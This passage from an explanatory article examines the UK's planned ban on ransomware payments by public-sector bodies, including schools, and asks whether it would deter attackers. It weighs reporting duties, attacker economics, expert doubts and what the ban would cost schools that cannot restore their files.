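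On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office named schools among the bodies that the ban will cover. The ban is not yet law. The government plans to include it in the National Security Bill, and a National Cyber Action Plan with further measures is due later in December. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover extortion based only on stolen data, and that organisations that break it will face sanctions, including fines. If so, a school that had restored its own files still could not pay to keep stolen data private.

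The government's announcements no longer include the prevention regime. Martin reports that medium and large organisations will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, but will have to disclose a payment only after making it. The Cabinet Office describes this as a duty on businesses, so it may not apply to state schools. The new duty is separate from the existing duty to tell the ICO, which also has a 72-hour deadline.

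The Cabinet Office's announcement does not mention 3AM, and it is unclear whether the DfE, the NCSC or any other public body has commented on Bitdefender's disclosure.

### Would a ban protect schools?

The government argues that criminals will lose interest in victims who can't pay. The affiliate in the earlier example makes an average of £2,000 from a school, or £50 an hour. If a ban cut the average to £200, the affiliate would make £5 an hour, or £10 if an AI model halved the work. A ban that criminals believed in could therefore outweigh the time saved by using AI.

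But a ban can prevent only the payments that schools would otherwise make. If Boyer is right that public bodies hardly ever pay, the average may already be close to the lower figure. An affiliate may also earn something by selling stolen data, whether or not the school pays.

Sceptics also doubt that attackers choose their victims carefully enough to notice a ban. Zorz describes a workshop that the think tank RUSI held in early 2025 with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some thought a ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunists who don't single out the UK. They added that UK victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total, so the gangs would lose little income. This is expert opinion rather than data, but it fits the evidence that ransomware crews rarely seek out schools.

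Attackers may also not know which victims are banned from paying, because the government will not publish a full list of the critical infrastructure providers covered by the ban. According to Martin, the government gave no answer to a question about how a ban could put off criminals who are unaware that it covers their victim. The problem is smaller for schools, because an intruder who reads a few files will know that the victim is a school. But by then the intruder is already inside, and running the encryptor takes little extra effort.

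Academy trusts in England have been banned from paying ransoms since September 2025, while council-run schools have had no equivalent national rule. This difference provides an unplanned, partial test of whether payment bans deter attackers. If they do, ransomware should have become less common in academies relative to similar council-run schools. Nobody seems to have published that comparison. It would need to allow for school size and age range, since most secondary schools are academies and secondaries report more ransomware than primaries.

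A ban on paying mainly harms a school with no usable backup. A working decryption key might spare it some of the rebuilding that the Active Learning Trust had to do. For coursework that exists nowhere else, paying could be the only chance of recovery. Even then, paying may fail, because the criminals may not have a working key, as in the JADEPUFFER attack.

Paying to prevent a leak is a worse bargain, because the criminals keep their copy of the files and the school has only their promise not to publish or sell it. Still, some headteachers would want to pay if the files included child protection records, and the ban would stop them.

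The Cabinet Office has announced £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses to accompany the ban, but it has not said what extra help a school will get if it isn't allowed to pay and can't restore its files. A fine for paying anyway would presumably come out of the same budget as the repairs.
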